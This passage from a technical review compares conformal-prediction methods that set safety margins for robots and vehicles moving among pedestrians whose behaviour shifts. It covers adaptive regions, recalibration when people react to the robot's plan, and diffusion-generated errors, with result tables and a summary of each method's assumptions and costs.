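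The table shows results for the most crowded setting in each scene, averaged over 100 runs. The researchers report how much of the time the robot kept its distance, not the number of collisions.

| Scene | Planner | Time at a safe distance | Travel time | Average closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 65 pedestrians | Basic | 87.2% | 21.2 s | 0.24 cells |
| ETH, 65 pedestrians | Forecasts only | 94.3% | 21.9 s | 0.36 cells |
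| ETH, 65 pedestrians | Adaptive regions | 96.7% | 22.6 s | 0.42 cells |
| Hotel, 55 pedestrians | Basic | 92.1% | 20.2 s | 0.36 cells |
| Hotel, 55 pedestrians | Forecasts only | 95.7% | 20.3 s | 0.48 cells |
| Hotel, 55 pedestrians | Adaptive regions | 98.2% | 20.3 s | 0.60 cells |
| GC, 200 pedestrians | Basic | 89.5% | 39.6 s | 0.22 cells |
| GC, 200 pedestrians | Forecasts only | 93.1% | 65.7 s | 0.20 cells |
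| GC, 200 pedestrians | Adaptive regions | 95.1% | 74.3 s | 0.25 cells |

Only the planner with adaptive regions reached the 95% target in all nine settings that Sheng and colleagues tried. In the GC crowd, it took 88% longer than the basic planner, but most of the extra time came from avoiding the forecast positions, and the regions added 13%.

The last column shows that a good average does not guarantee that each run is safe. In the GC crowd, the robot kept the required distance 95.1% of the time, but its closest approach averaged 0.25 cells, half that distance, so many runs must have included at least one violation.

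The experiment is also a weak test of the update rule. Sheng and colleagues used a window of 30 recent errors and a step size of 0.0008. At a working value near 5%, the radius is the largest of the 30 errors, and the update would change this only after more than 20 misses in a row. Most of the adaptation must therefore have come from the sliding window.

### When the robot's own plan causes the shift

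Unlike recorded pedestrians, real ones react to a robot. When new margins change how the robot drives, people may respond differently. The calibration data behind those margins then no longer apply, and recalibrating changes the robot's plan again.

Two papers from November 2025 address this circularity by alternating between driving and recalibrating. Their methods offer different guarantees while this process is under way.

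In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) start with a radius large enough to be safe and then try to shrink it. They run the current plan many times and calculate a conformal radius q from the pedestrians' behaviour. This radius is valid only for the plan that produced the data, so for the next plan they add an allowance for how much people could react to the change.

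The allowance rests on two assumptions. A small change in the robot's actions can change a pedestrian's path by only a proportionately small amount, and a small change in the radius can change the robot's plan by only a proportionately small amount. Multiplying the two limits gives κ, the most that a pedestrian's path can change, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. If the old radius is r, the new one must satisfy

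r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

For example, if r is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 m. The radius has shrunk by 0.96 m, so people may react by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 m, and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. If q is larger than r, the radius must grow, and the formula becomes (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ < 1.

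The safety guarantee holds in every round, provided the planner finds a path, but it doesn't ensure that the radius settles. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ensure this only if a stable radius exists and κ is below 1/3. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error. This bound is 0.67 for κ = 0.25.

The first experiment simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. By design, the predictor ignores this reaction. With a 90% coverage target and 1,000 runs per round, the radius fell from its large initial value to about 0.78 (the required separation was 0.8 in the same units), and coverage stayed on target. Recalibrating without the allowance reduced coverage almost to zero in the early rounds, but coverage later recovered. Two methods that calibrated only once had a radius of about 0.54 and ended with almost no coverage.

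The second experiment, with a drone among five others, is less convincing as a safety test. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one round and to about 1 m after five, and coverage stayed above 90%. But none of the methods had any collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The experiment also used a κ of 0.6, well above the limit in the convergence proof, so the proof can't explain why the radius settled.

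The assumption of proportionate reactions may be hard to defend at a real crossing. A slightly slower car can make a pedestrian cross instead of wait, which changes her position by several metres. κ would have to be very large to cover such a jump. The method also needs at least 150 runs of each plan to get any usable radius at these confidence levels. The proof covers a plan that stays fixed throughout each run.

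Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, start instead with no margin. They run the controller, record how the agents behave, calculate new radii for an LSTM's forecasts and move the current radii most of the way towards the new ones. They repeat this until the radii stop changing. One version also retrains the LSTM in each round.

Their convergence proof uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the trajectories in one distribution must be moved to turn it into another. They assume limits on how much a shift can change the radii and on how much a change in the radii can shift the trajectories. If the product of these limits is below 1, the process converges. With a product of 0.5, each full update at least halves the remaining distance. The safety guarantee applies to the stable result, not to the rounds before it.

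In the simulations, two or three vehicles cross a circular area. Only one vehicle uses the margins when there are two, but all of them do when there are three. Both one-time and repeated calibration use 1,000 trajectories in total. A run is successful if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 s without a collision, and travel times include only successful runs.

| Vehicles | Calibration | Collisions | Successful runs | Travel time | Misses |
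|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43.0% | 57.0% | 6.10 s | Not applicable |
| 2 | Once | 0.0% | 90.5% | 7.64 s | 0.3% |
| 2 | Repeated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.67 s | 12.35% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 97.0% | 6.83 s | 4.1% |
| 3 | None | 35.2% | 24.5% | 8.72 s | Not applicable |
| 3 | Once | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.04 s | 40.4% |
| 3 | Repeated | 1.0% | 87.5% | 13.29 s | 11.0% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 0.0% | 97.0% | 11.90 s | 7.1% |

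The permitted miss rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. One-time calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, causing deadlocks, but missed at four times the permitted rate with three. Robot-induced shift can therefore make a fixed margin too wide or too narrow, so adding more margin isn't always the right response.

Repeated calibration with retraining had the most successful runs in both cases. Without retraining, the three-vehicle result was less stable. The miss rate was slightly above target, and when Binny and Dixit let the process continue past its stopping point, the radii started to change again. The convergence condition probably didn't hold in that case.

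Starting without margins is acceptable only in simulation. In the two-vehicle test, 42.5% of runs in the initial round ended in a collision, and 6.5% still did two rounds later. Starting with a very large radius, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do, is more suitable for a real robot, although the robot may make little progress at first.

### Generating errors for changed environments

Some changes can be detected before they cause any misses. For example, a car can count the vehicles around it or measure how far it can see. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use such a measurement to choose the calibration data. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the prediction errors typical for each value of the measured quantity.

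In operation, the robot measures the quantity, generates several hundred errors for that value and calculates a radius from them. The generated errors won't match the real ones exactly, so Rahaman and colleagues enlarge the radius with a form of robust conformal prediction. The enlargement now has to cover only the shift between the generated and the real errors, which should be much smaller than the shift between the old environment and the new one.

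The researchers estimate the size of that gap from a few real trajectories recorded under similar conditions, or from the nearest conditions for which they have data. The guarantee fails if the measured quantity does not capture the change. For example, a model that depends on traffic density would not respond to a new priority rule.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. In ten test environments, these agents moved slightly faster than in the original data, and their goals were further to the side in each successive environment. The measured quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model was trained on every second environment, so four of the five new environments lay between two used in training.

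When the vehicle kept its initial plan, a radius based on the original data led to frequent safety violations, and one based on generated errors without the extra allowance led to some. Both versions with the allowance kept coverage at the 90% target and were almost always safe. Replanning reduced collisions even for the methods with poor coverage, so collision counts alone would have understated the coverage problem.

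Planning alone took about 42 ms per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 errors brought the total to less than 0.5 s. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but their simulated vehicle takes a step every 0.125 s. If each plan took close to half a second, a real vehicle would have to replan less often or use a faster computer. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the robot itself to future work.

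### Coverage, assumptions and cost

Engineers can combine several of these methods because they respond to different shifts. But after a new priority rule takes effect, none of them can widen the margin until the first few pedestrians have stepped out.

| Method | Shift it covers | Main assumption | Cost in caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sums | Any shift that increases the model's one-step errors | Engineers know the normal size of the errors | Slowing down for false alarms |
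| Distance from training data | Changed inputs | Unfamiliar tracks are hard to forecast | Slowing down for harmless cases, such as a steady runner |
| Gradient score | Unfamiliar observed tracks and scenes | The score moves in a known direction, which failed on Argoverse | Many false alarms at an AUROC near 70% |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Any shift, but only on average and after misses | The robot can act safely when the region is infinite | Wide regions after misses; up to 13% longer travel in the GC crowd |
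| Radius with an allowance for reactions | People's reactions to a new plan | Reactions are proportionate, with a known limit | A very large radius at first, 8 m in the drone test |
| Repeated recalibration | People's reactions, once the radii have settled | The combined sensitivity is below 1 | Less than one-time calibration with two vehicles, but early rounds are unsafe |
| Generated errors | Changes that follow a measurable quantity | Engineers have data from similar conditions | An extra margin for the generator's mistakes, and slower replanning |
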